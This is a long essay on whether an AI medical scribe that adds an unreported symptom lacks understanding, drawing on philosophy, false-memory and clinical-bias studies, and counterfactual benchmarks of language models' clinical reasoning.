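Some kinds of understanding seem to need experience. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, which people know from having bodies, while a model has only the word. Nausea is similar. But Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. People might usually learn what nausea is like by feeling sick, but understanding it might require only the knowledge they gain.

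The added symptom has no bearing on whether a model understands in Searle's sense. He assumed that the replies from the room were perfect, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the note contains mistakes. A critic who has this kind of understanding in mind should drop the vomiting example, because it suggests that better notes would change the conclusion.

### Giving the right answers

Many researchers define understanding by what a system can do. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) treats a subject as a set of questions, and defines understanding it as being able to answer them satisfactorily. For the patient with nausea, the questions might include what she reported, what she denied, what the doctor should ask next, and what would change if she had been unable to keep water down. Philosophers often give special weight to questions like the last one, about what would happen if the facts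 were different.

Nobody can ask every question, so a tester has to sample. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of randomly chosen questions that is enough to be 95 per cent sure of estimating the share of right answers to within a margin m:

n = ln(40) / (2m²)

A margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 questions. One wrong entry in one note is a sample of one, chosen because it was wrong. It shows that the model's answers are not perfect, which matters if "satisfactorily" means "always", but it is very weak evidence of the overall share of satisfactory answers. *Understanding Understanding* adds that an answer with an explanation is worth many answers without one. For example, a reader who sees "no vomiting, keeping down normal meals" in a note learns how the writer would treat other patients who are eating normally.

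A correct explanation is weaker evidence of understanding if the system doesn't act on it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, then ended a line that had to rhyme with "out" with the word "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. A model might likewise write "vomiting" in a summary but, if asked, say that the patient never mentioned it, passing one test of understanding and failing another about the same fact.

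Van Dijk and colleagues defend a less strict version. They argue that people can't observe understanding in one another either, and attribute it because doing so helps predict behaviour. A doctor who assumes that a scribe understood the consultation expects its note not to add anything nobody said. If that expectation usually holds, the assumption is useful, even if a note occasionally lists vomiting that the patient never reported. This is a reasonable account of why people attribute understanding to a scribe, but it doesn't help a doctor predict which notes will contain such errors.

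This is the only definition so far under which the vomiting example counts directly as evidence, and it counts as one wrong answer.

### A model of the situation

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements. The other calculates it as

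d = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On a particular test the table scores 83 per cent and the formula only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who defines understanding by test results would prefer the table. But if the table has entries for one second and two seconds and nothing between, it has no answer for a second and a half, while the formula gives about 11 metres. Many people would say that the formula captures something about falling objects that the table doesn't.

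On this view, understanding depends on what a system has inside it. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are mental models of things and their causes, and doubt that statistical learning alone produces such models. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a lower standard, under which a system understands something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is reliably connected to the thing, and supports good predictions. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard, but in a "fractured" way that falls short of the unified understanding scientists aim for. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues that even a good internal model of the world would not amount to human-level understanding.

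*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding as having a mental model that supports robust competence, and says that predictive success alone can't establish it. A system that had learned that nausea often comes with vomiting would understand something true about illness, but that understanding could lead it to write "vomiting" in the note of a patient who never reported it. To leave the word out, the system also needs a model of the consultation that keeps track of what the patient said, what she denied and what never came up. Predicting well doesn't guarantee that it has one.

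*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three levels, each tied to a kind of structure that researchers have found inside language models. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, so "threw up", "emesis" and "vomiting" all activate one internal representation. State-of-the-world understanding connects these representations into facts and can update them as a situation changes. Principled understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a general procedure that produces them. A faithful medical summary mostly needs state-of-the-world understanding. If a patient reports only nausea, the model must connect "nausea" to her but not "vomiting", and add "vomiting" if she mentions it later.

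Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that models always work at these levels. They describe a "motley mix" of memorised text, crude shortcuts and general procedures running side by side, where a bad shortcut can override a good procedure. In their later paper, they say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal machinery that reflects the relevant facts and how they depend on one another. The model must have this machinery, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and the machinery must control what the model writes.

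Several different failures could add "vomiting" to a summary, and the finished note would look the same in each case. The model might have no way of separating what a patient said from what patients usually say. It might have a way to do this that the consultation didn't activate, perhaps because the wording was unusual. It might track symptoms well but lose track of who was speaking, and attribute the doctor's question to the patient. Or it might represent the record correctly but still write the stock phrase because that association had a stronger effect on the output.

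On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the added symptom is good evidence that the model did not understand this case, at least when it wrote that word, but poor evidence that it never understands any case. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold, or how reliably that understanding governs the output. The critics' broad conclusion is about depth, but the error may reflect a weak hold.

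A critic can fairly object that this makes the models hard to fault, since a defender can explain any mistake by saying that the right machinery was present but overruled. That explanation is credible only if someone looks inside the model and finds the machinery. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, and they are equally cautious about successes, which may come from shortcuts. For a doctor relying on the note, understanding that is easily overruled may be as dangerous as no understanding at all.

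Keller and Eisenmann object to all-or-nothing verdicts for a different reason. They point out that human abilities vary by degree and between people, and see no reason to infer from one type of failure that a model lacks an ability altogether. They also reject the idea that a simple training goal must produce simple processing. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, but it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025), however, argues that a simple account of communication that works for humans can't apply to language models as developers now build and train them.

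### Three kinds of pattern

Calling what a model does "pattern-matching" doesn't rule out understanding, because a table of word counts, a doctor's outline of a disease and the formula for falling objects all describe patterns. Queloz and Beckmann make this point with a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. Even if she refuses to talk about understanding, she has to ask whether the model matched superficial features of the case or the way that causes and symptoms depend on one another. They think she is then using the idea of understanding under another name.

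The pattern a model matches might be in the surface words. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people at choosing the statement that fitted an argument. But words such as "not" often indicated the correct answer, and when researchers removed that clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

The pattern might instead be an abstract structure that stays the same when the words change. In an illness script, for example, "brought up her lunch" fills the same slot as "vomiting". Or the pattern might be a rule that the model applies to the facts it is given, such as "list a symptom as reported only if the patient reported it".

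Two invented patients show where pattern-matching and understanding differ. The typical patient says, "I've had nausea and vomiting since last night." The atypical one says, "Food turns my stomach, but I'm eating three meals a day and keeping them down."

| What the model matches | Note for the typical patient | Note for the atypical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Surface words | Nausea and vomiting | Stomach pain |
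| The usual illness script | Nausea and vomiting | Nausea and vomiting |
| The rule about reported symptoms | Nausea and vomiting | Nausea, no vomiting |

For the typical patient, all three notes are correct, so nobody could tell from them how the model works. For the atypical patient, surface matching goes wrong because "stomach" often appears with "pain". Script matching correctly identifies nausea in a sentence that never uses the word, but then adds vomiting, which usually accompanies nausea, even though the patient has ruled it out.

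Adding a symptom the patient never reported can therefore result from a fairly sophisticated process. A model has to identify a turned stomach as nausea before it can add a symptom that usually accompanies nausea. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a model that inferred a probable diagnosis from a pregnant patient's symptoms, then used that diagnosis to identify another symptom worth asking about. A doctor should reason the same way when choosing the next question. But if the model had listed that symptom in a summary as something the patient reported, it would have been an unsupported addition.

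A rule can be a bad one, such as "write 'and vomiting' after 'nausea'." Whichever kind of pattern was responsible, the critics need to show that the model wrote what is usual where it should have followed this patient's facts.

### The sense that summaries can test

That complaint is about case-specific reasoning and doesn't depend on whether a model is conscious or whether its words refer to things in the world. Case-specific reasoning means producing an output that depends on the facts of the case and changes correctly when they change. If the atypical patient had said she couldn't keep her meals down, the note should report vomiting. If she had eaten two meals a day instead of three, the entry about vomiting should not change.

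Summaries can provide evidence of whether a system reasons about a case or completes patterns, but single errors are a poor way to collect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a record mentions nausea but not vomiting, a system that reasons adds vomiting 2 per cent of the time, and a system that completes patterns adds it 62 per cent of the time. This error is then 31 times as likely from the pattern-completing system, but each summary that correctly leaves vomiting out is about 2.6 times as likely from the reasoning system. If the summaries are independent, four correct ones outweigh one error.

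The comparison distinguishes the two systems only if the pattern-completer makes the mistake often. If it follows the learned association over the patient's account just 2 per cent of the time, the two systems have the same error rate and counting errors can't tell them apart. A program that copies the patient's sentences will also change its output whenever the sentences change, without any reasoning. A useful test has to change a fact whose consequence nobody states, as with the meals the patient kept down, so that neither copying her words nor adding the usual symptom gives the right note.

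## Whether people who understand make the same mistake

Premise 3 is that a system that understood the case would not have added the symptom. Students' mistakes are a good test of this premise because students understand the word "bed" and can follow a story about a visit to the doctor. If people who understand what they heard or read still add things that weren't there, the premise is false as stated.

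### The word that was not on the list

In 1959 the psychologist James Deese reported that people who hear a list of related words often recall one that was not on it. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott developed his method in *Creating False Memories* (1995). They read students lists such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", in which every word was associated with one they had left out, in this case "sleep". In their first experiment, the students heard lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered straight afterwards. The students included the missing word 40 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, with lists of 15 words, they did so 55 per cent of the time.

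Later in the second experiment, the students looked at a mixture of old and new words and marked the ones they had heard. For lists they had already tried to recall, they marked the missing word 81 per cent of the time and the words they had heard 79 per cent of the time. They said they remembered the moment of hearing the missing words about as often as the real ones.

How often people falsely recall a word depends heavily on the list they hear. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all designed to produce this error, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60 per cent of people falsely recalled "sleep" after hearing words associated with it, but only 10 per cent made the same mistake with the list for "king".

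Someone who knew no English might garble the list but would have no reason to add "sleep". The students made the error because they knew what the words meant and which ones go together. But a list has no plot, so this result is only weak evidence of whether people make the same error when they have to follow what happened to somebody.

### Steps that the story left out

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested memory for stories about routine events. They used the word "script" for a person's general knowledge of how such an event goes. A restaurant script includes sitting down, ordering, eating and paying. If a story says only that a man ordered lasagna and later paid and left, the reader can infer from the script that he probably ate it.

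In one experiment, 18 students each read 18 stories of about eight lines and tried to recall them after a 20-minute task. In one story, John feels bad and goes to the doctor. He checks in with the receptionist and looks through some magazines, and a nurse asks him to undress. The story never says that she weighs him or takes his blood pressure, but both belong to the script, the usual series of events in a visit to the doctor. When students had read only one story based on a script, 19 per cent of the actions they recalled were unstated steps of this kind. When they had also read a parallel story, such as Bill's visit to the dentist, the share was 31 per cent.

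A second experiment asked 45 students how sure they were that they had read particular sentences, from 1 (sure they had not) to 7 (sure they had). After one story, sentences from the text averaged 5.46, unstated steps from the script 3.91, and other false statements 1.71. The students could still partly tell what they had read from what they had assumed. But the rating for unstated steps rose to 4.62 with two parallel stories and 4.81 with three.

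Bower and colleagues suggest that reading a story leaves a record of its sentences and also activates the general script. As the record fades, a step can feel familiar because the reader saw it in this story, saw it in a similar one, or knows it from the script. A doctor who writes up three nauseated patients at the end of a morning might mix them up in the same way.

The script that produced the false memories also let the readers understand the stories. Without it, they would not have falsely remembered the blood-pressure check, but they also would not have known why a nurse was asking John to undress. Children get better at using scripts as they grow older, but *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* argues that this does not always make their memories more accurate.

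Patients also fill gaps when they report their symptoms. *Cultural Scripts of Traumatic Stress* cites studies of concussion, depression and premenstrual distress in which people's later reports reflected both what they had felt and what they thought such conditions were like. The source record may therefore already contain a symptom the patient never had.

### What doctors see when they expect it

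An illness script is the medical version of a restaurant script. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* divides it into the conditions that make a disease likely, what goes wrong in the body, and the resulting signs and symptoms. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a young woman holding the left side of her head. A doctor thinks of migraine and asks whether the pain is severe and throbbing. If it is, the doctor may assume without asking that sleep relieves it, as it often does in migraine. That can be a sensible way to save time in a diagnosis, but if the doctor then wrote "patient reports relief with sleep", the note would contain something the patient never reported, even though the doctor understood the case well.

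That example is hypothetical, but clinicians in experiments have reported signs that were absent. In *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features*, LeBlanc (2000) showed 20 medical students photographs of patients with textbook signs of a disease. Each photograph came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was sometimes right and sometimes plausible but wrong. The students had to list the important signs they could see while looking at the photograph.

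When LeBlanc suggested the wrong diagnosis, the students reported 26.5 per cent of the signs that would have supported it, although two specialists had agreed that none of those signs was in the pictures. When she suggested the right diagnosis, they reported 5.7 per cent of the same signs. Twenty family-medicine residents, with 6 to 18 months of further training, reported 23.8 and 8.4 per cent respectively.

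Experts can make this mistake too. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave four leading children's radiologists a set of chest X-rays, some of them difficult to read. Each difficult film came with one of two notes. One described a child with a fever, a cough and rapid breathing, which fits bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The other described a child who was well and needed a routine check before an operation. On difficult films from healthy children, the radiologists reported each sign of bronchiolitis an average of 28 per cent of the time with the first note and 14 per cent with the second. On difficult films from children who did have bronchiolitis, the note made almost no difference.

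Norman and colleagues point out that using the note can be good practice. A heart can look enlarged on an X-ray because the patient was standing at an angle, so a radiologist needs other information to decide whether the shadow matters. But the doctor who ordered the scan already knows about the fever and cough, and may count them twice if they influenced the radiologist's report, as with the "fever" in the chest X-ray summary.

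Unlike the added vomiting, the errors made by LeBlanc's students usually came from misreading something that was there. They took a tan for jaundice, or cheeks swollen by mumps for the round face typical of Cushing's disease, a hormone disorder. She describes an earlier experiment by Brooks and colleagues in which students who had the correct diagnosis in mind found more of the signs in the picture but did not report more of the typical signs missing from it. A transcript that never mentions vomiting is closer to that experiment, because it contains nothing a reader could mistake for a report of vomiting.

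Doctors may also add little when they recall a written case. In *How Malpractice and Error Cases Influence Information Recall in General Practice Residents*, 89 first-year residents read four case descriptions and wrote down what they remembered. Depending on the type of case, they correctly recalled between 12 and 19 per cent of the clinical details, while their own interpretations came to 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. Unlike Roediger and McDermott's lists, the cases were not designed to tempt readers into adding a particular detail.

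None of these experiments asked doctors to summarise a consultation with the transcript in front of them. Clinicians' notes do contain unsupported statements, but the audits don't show how many came from false expectations.

### How much one error can prove

The human evidence refutes premise 3 in its original form. It also refutes the fairer version, that a system which understood the case would not replace what this patient said with what is usual in other cases. Bower's readers understood the story about John, but they still replaced part of it with what usually happens at the doctor's.

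The fact that people make the same mistake doesn't show that language models understand their patients. A program with no understanding might add "vomiting" just as a student adds "sleep", but for a different reason. Still, if people who understand often make the error, it is weak evidence that a system lacks understanding. If they make it with probability r, one error can favour the hypothesis of no understanding by a factor of at most 1/r, even if a system without understanding would make it every time. On Roediger and McDermott's longer lists, r was 0.55, so the factor for one false "sleep" could be at most 1.8. If a careful doctor with the transcript to hand added an unmentioned symptom in only one of every hundred notes, the factor could be as high as 100. Critics therefore need to find conditions in which people who understand almost never make the mistake.

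### The critics' replies

The students had to rely on memory, while a doctor with a transcript can check it. A language model is in the doctor's position, because its input contains the whole record. This difference is relevant to understanding because it rules out forgetting as an innocent explanation of the error. Other innocent explanations remain, such as inattention, and the radiologists made errors even with the evidence in view, though that evidence was ambiguous. Hannah and Brooks (2006), in *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, found that a suggestion could bias people's choice of category even with clear pictures, explicit rules and no time pressure. Their task, however, did not involve reporting what somebody had said.

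Researchers have also given the word lists to language models. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, put the list in each model's input and then asked whether particular words had been on it. The models sometimes said yes to a related word that had not been on it, although they were generally more accurate than people. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, compared larger and smaller versions of three open models and found that the larger ones did not falsely report the missing word. The researchers had deliberately avoided having the models work through the problem in writing first. Together, the results suggest that learning from text does not make the error unavoidable.

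Cao and colleagues also tested facts of the form "the person is in the place", using up to 20 facts that shared a person or a place. As the number of shared facts rose, the models still recognised nearly all the true pairs but accepted more false ones that recombined people and places from the list. Apparently the models still had the facts but accepted false pairs because they looked familiar. In a medical summary, this kind of error would be more likely to attribute a father's ulcer to the patient than to invent a symptom such as vomiting.

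Critics can also reply that a doctor can explain why an entry belongs in the note. That ability also bears on understanding, provided the explanation points to the patient's words. Roediger and McDermott's students could have sincerely defended "sleep" by saying that they remembered hearing it, but they would have been wrong. A doctor who defends "vomiting" by saying that it often comes with nausea explains only why the symptom is likely. The doctor can't point to the patient's words, because the patient never reported vomiting.

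Someone can also ask the doctor to check. If the doctor looks at the transcript and crosses out "vomiting", the error was a lapse by someone who can tell what the patient said from what patients usually say. A lapse is a much poorer explanation if the doctor looks and insists that the patient reported it. How the doctor responds when asked to check is better evidence about understanding than how often the doctor needs to be asked, which is a measure of reliability.

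People do not always pass this test. In a further experiment, LeBlanc suggested a competing diagnosis after students had already considered the first, and the students mostly did not reinterpret the signs they had reported. Suggesting another diagnosis is less direct than asking "is this sign really there?", so the result doesn't show that a direct request would fail. But it is a reason not to assume that anyone who understands will correct every error on a second look.

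The last reply is that a doctor is responsible for the note, and a program is not. Responsibility matters a great deal to a patient whose record is wrong, and it may give doctors a reason to be careful, but it is separate from understanding. A doctor who moved to a country without malpractice suits would not understand patients any less, and a company could accept legal liability for its software without changing how the software works. Thinking about blame doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. The general practice residents recalled 12 per cent of the clinical details from cases that involved malpractice and 19 per cent from neutral ones, perhaps because the malpractice drew their attention away from the medicine.

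### A version of premise 3 that survives

The replies about the transcript, the explanation and the check can be combined into a narrower premise:

*A system that understood the case would rarely go on reporting a symptom as the patient's own account if it had the record in view, the record contained nothing to mistake for that symptom, and someone had asked it to check the entry against the record.*

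People who understand sometimes stand by their mistakes, so the argument has to use "rarely" instead of "never". Its conclusion then has to weaken from "the model did not understand the case" to "the model probably did not understand it".

The added "vomiting" meets the condition about the record if nobody raised the subject. The "fever" in the X-ray summary is less clear, because a reader could take "chills" to mean that the patient was feverish. But both errors are in first drafts, and the narrower premise applies only to errors that survive a check, so a critic who has only the finished summary cannot use that premise.

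Some critics will object that a competent doctor should not need to be asked. This is a strong complaint about reliability, and a clinic could reasonably reject an AI scribe because of it, since a busy clinician may never ask and the symptom will stay in the chart. But if needing to be asked showed a lack of understanding, it would show the same about the students who heard "sleep" and the radiologists who saw signs of disease in healthy lungs.

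The narrower premise also doesn't imply that a system understands if it leaves out symptoms the patient never reported. A program that deleted every symptom word missing from the transcript would always remove "vomiting" without understanding what anyone said.

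## Tests that change the facts of the case

When a patient reports nausea and vomiting, a model could include both in its note because she reported them or because the phrase is common. A counterfactual test distinguishes between these explanations by changing one fact so that the usual phrase becomes wrong, then checking whether the note changes too.

The tester has to compare the model's answers to both versions of the case. If a model fails the unusual version, it may lack the medical knowledge, or the case may be hard for anyone. Those explanations are weaker if the model got the ordinary version right and then gave the same answer when the deciding fact was different.

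A good test also includes changes that should not affect the answer, such as a typing error or a new name for the patient. Without them, a program could pass by reacting to every change. The test still needs changes that should affect the answer, because otherwise a program that ignored the record would pass.

### Four records of one patient

These four invented records all describe a patient with nausea:

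| The record | Faithful note | What pattern completion would tend to produce |
|---|---|---|
| She feels nauseated, and nobody mentions vomiting | Nausea | Nausea and vomiting |
| She feels nauseated and says "no vomiting" | Nausea, no vomiting | Nausea, no vomiting |
| She feels nauseated, and since stomach surgery she retches but cannot vomit | Nausea, unable to vomit since surgery | Nausea and vomiting, or "denies vomiting" |
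| She says, "It's like being on a ferry all day", and nobody mentions vomiting | Nausea | Travel sickness, or nausea and vomiting |

The record with the denial is the least useful, because, as with "nausea without emesis", a model could get it right by either route.

The surgery record is harder. Surgeons treat severe acid reflux by wrapping the top of the stomach around the lower end of the gullet, and some patients cannot vomit afterwards. "Denies vomiting" would be true of this patient but misleading, because doctors usually find the absence of vomiting reassuring, and here it shows nothing about how ill she is. To write a good note, the model has to connect the operation with the symptom. The record also has to include her statement that she can't vomit. Many people still can after this surgery, so a model that inferred it from the operation alone would be adding an unsupported claim.

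The ferry record should produce the same note as the plain one. A model that relies on the word "nausea" might add vomiting to its note on the plain record but not to its note on the ferry record, where the word doesn't appear. The ferry note could then be correct just because the word is missing, which the tester would notice only by comparing the two notes.

Most of the published medical tests ask for a diagnosis or an exam answer instead of a summary. They provide evidence about whether models take a changed fact into account, but less evidence about what models write when information is missing from the record.

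### Removing the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical exam set and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". In their example, the correct option had been "Reassurance". A model that concludes that the patient needs only reassurance should choose the new option, because no other option fits. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

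All six models did worse on the altered questions, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose scores fell least, were the only reasoning models in the study, meaning models that are trained to work through a problem before answering.

Bedi and colleagues set too strict a standard when they argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed. A test-taker can answer the original question by seeing that one option is better than the others, but answering the altered question requires confidence that every remaining option is wrong. If a doctor correctly rejected each of four wrong options 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the chance of rejecting all four would be 0.95^4, or 81 per cent,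 although the same doctor might get nearly all the original questions right. This alone could cause a loss of 10 or 15 points. A loss of 38 points is much harder to explain this way, but the study had no human test-takers, so nobody knows how many points a doctor would lose.

More reasoning does not always help models with this kind of question. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models through 30 sets of medical tests, including an older one that uses "none of the above". Setting OpenAI's gpt-oss models to reason more raised their scores on all but two of the tests with a definite right answer, and the none-of-the-above test was one of those two.

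### Cancelling the familiar clue

A tester can also keep the familiar clue and add a fact that cancels it. This may produce what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar problem brings a familiar solution to mind and people stop looking for a better one.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions written to provoke this mistake. In one, a patient who has no brain takes a drug that prevents blood clots. In exam questions, this drug often leads to bleeding in the brain, and GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible in this patient. Another question involves taking blood pressure from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 answered that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

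Five physicians averaged 66 per cent on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52 per cent, and o1 got 48. A panel of doctors had judged the questions reasonable for a new medical graduate, so the physicians' score is low, and the traps evidently work on people too. But physicians and models don't always miss the same questions. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 per cent and the physicians 36.

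Warner and colleagues reran these questions on the models they tested, which scored 37 per cent on average. They included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but also dozens of much smaller models that would pull the average down, so we can't infer much from it about the best ones.

The medical study closest to the four nausea records is *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 5,383 pairs of patient accounts. Each pair starts with a case that has two leading diagnoses. The researchers used a language model to find the features that favoured the correct diagnosis and replace them with features of its rival. Most of the text stayed the same, but the rival was now the correct answer. Their main measure is

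trap rate = pairs in which the model repeats the old diagnosis ÷ pairs in which it got the original case right

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3 per cent of the original cases correctly. When the evidence in those cases was changed to support a different diagnosis, it repeated the old diagnosis in 51.9 per cent of them, switched to the new correct one in about 29 per cent, and gave some other answer in the remaining 19 per cent. Among the cases each model had first diagnosed correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis in 60.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0 per cent.

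This is the behaviour critics describe, and it was common. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96 per cent, so faulty questions can't explain most of it. But the researchers chose cases in which the two diagnoses were almost equally likely to begin with, so much of the unchanged text still suited the old diagnosis. No doctors took the test for comparison.

The models were also better at recognising the right diagnosis than at finding it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had helped to build the test, which included a pair of cases only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. When the same three models had to diagnose the altered cases themselves, they repeated the old diagnosis in 46 to 61 per cent of the pairs whose original case they had diagnosed correctly. Agreeing with a suggestion is easier than making one, so this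 doesn't prove that they had weighed the evidence, but it does make missing medical knowledge a less likely cause of the errors.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that more capable models have stronger expectations, so changing the facts is less likely to change their answers. The trap rate alone can't show this, because a model that guesses will rarely give the same diagnosis twice and so will have a low trap rate without reading carefully. Getting both cases in a pair right is a better sign of careful reading. GPT-5 did this most often among the models tested on their own, but for only 15.8 per cent of pairs.

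*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) also finds that models fail at clinical inference despite having the relevant knowledge, and describes the failures as "systematic, not stochastic". It concludes that making models larger will not be enough, but this forecast is based on models that are now more than a year old. The *MedEinst* results also come from 2025 models, and several generations have been released since.

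### How far a new fact should move a diagnosis

Real evidence rarely rules out a diagnosis; more often it makes the diagnosis somewhat more or less likely. Medical schools test whether students can judge this with script concordance questions, which describe a patient, name a possible diagnosis and then add a fact. For example, a question might propose a stomach infection in the patient with nausea, then add that she started a new antibiotic yesterday. The test-taker says whether the new fact makes an infection much less likely, a little less likely or more likely, or leaves its likelihood unchanged.

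Experts can disagree about such questions, so the usual scoring gives partial credit. If six of ten experts choose "a little less likely", three choose "much less likely" and one chooses "no different", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes 750 script concordance questions that McCoy and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports scores for four models and more than 1,500 students and doctors. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, with 63.6 per cent, while o1-preview, which usually beat it on medical tests, scored 58.5 per cent. The models matched or exceeded medical students on several of the exams but scored below senior trainees and fully qualified specialists.

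The models' errors don't quite fit the critics' account. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the models were systematically overconfident in their answers. McCoy told ICT&Health, in *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, that advanced models fail to update their conclusions when patient information changes, but also overestimate the relevance of trivial details. A program that completed the usual pattern whatever the record contained would underreact to new details, including trivial ones. Exam questions seldom include a fact for no reason, so models that have seen thousands of them may have learned to treat every detail as a clue. That would still be a learned habit, but a different one from adding "vomiting" to "nausea".

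### Changes that should make no difference

Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change its medical content. When Warner and colleagues did this with Kim's 100 trap questions, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points between runs. When they repeated the test without shuffling, it varied by only 2 points. GPT-5.1's score varied by 5 points with shuffling and 3 without. At least some of Grok 4's answers therefore depended on an option's position in the list.

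Patients' messages also vary in ways that matter even less. In *The Medium is the Message*, a study from MIT, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces and anxious or dramatic wording to messages without changing the symptoms. The four models they tested became more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. This is a reason to expect that the ferry wording in the nausea records could change the note, though a model has more room to vary when recommending care than when listing symptoms.

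Omar and colleagues (2025) planted one false detail in each of a set of clinical vignettes and concluded that models are "highly vulnerable" to such details. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of this kind of study, classes the design as unlike real use because it involves intentional misrepresentation. The design is also a poor test of whether models add symptoms, because a summary that repeats a planted detail is faithful to its record. The model makes this error only if it also supplies findings or explanations that the record doesn't contain.

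### Trick questions and real patients

A model can fail questions written to trap it and still do well on real patients' cases. OpenAI's o1 scored 18 points below the physicians on Kim's questions, but it outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks in a study that Science published in 2026. The tasks included real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The study first appeared as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

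"Superhuman" is a generous description of the model's performance. The Substack writer allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that five of the six experiments compared the model with physicians from earlier publications, who had seen different cases and had different graders. In the one direct comparison, the model scored 67 per cent when patients first arrived, while two senior physicians scored 50 to 55 per cent. By the time of admission, when more information was available, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

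The model's advantage was therefore clearest when information was scarce, which seems to contradict another result. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models tested on standard patient cases underperformed when information was lacking. According to Medical Economics, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when given complete information, but they failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80 per cent of the time. Both studies can be right, because one compared the model with doctors, who also struggle when they know little about a patient, and the other compared models with a fixed standard.

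Neither result applies directly to summaries, where even a good guess adds something the source doesn't support. A model could get better at diagnosis by inferring missing details well, without getting any better at writing faithful summaries.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Researchers outside medicine have used altered problems for years. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden text was a likely English sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding method is the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and found that adding one irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

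*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) caused more argument. It reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles passed a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Critics replied that a model could run out of permitted output before listing every move, because the shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. Some of the other puzzles had no solution, so failing them is not evidence about reasoning.

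Current models do far better on rule-following tasks, but they still make odd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would be right on all of 16 tries, four for each question in a group. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

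C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

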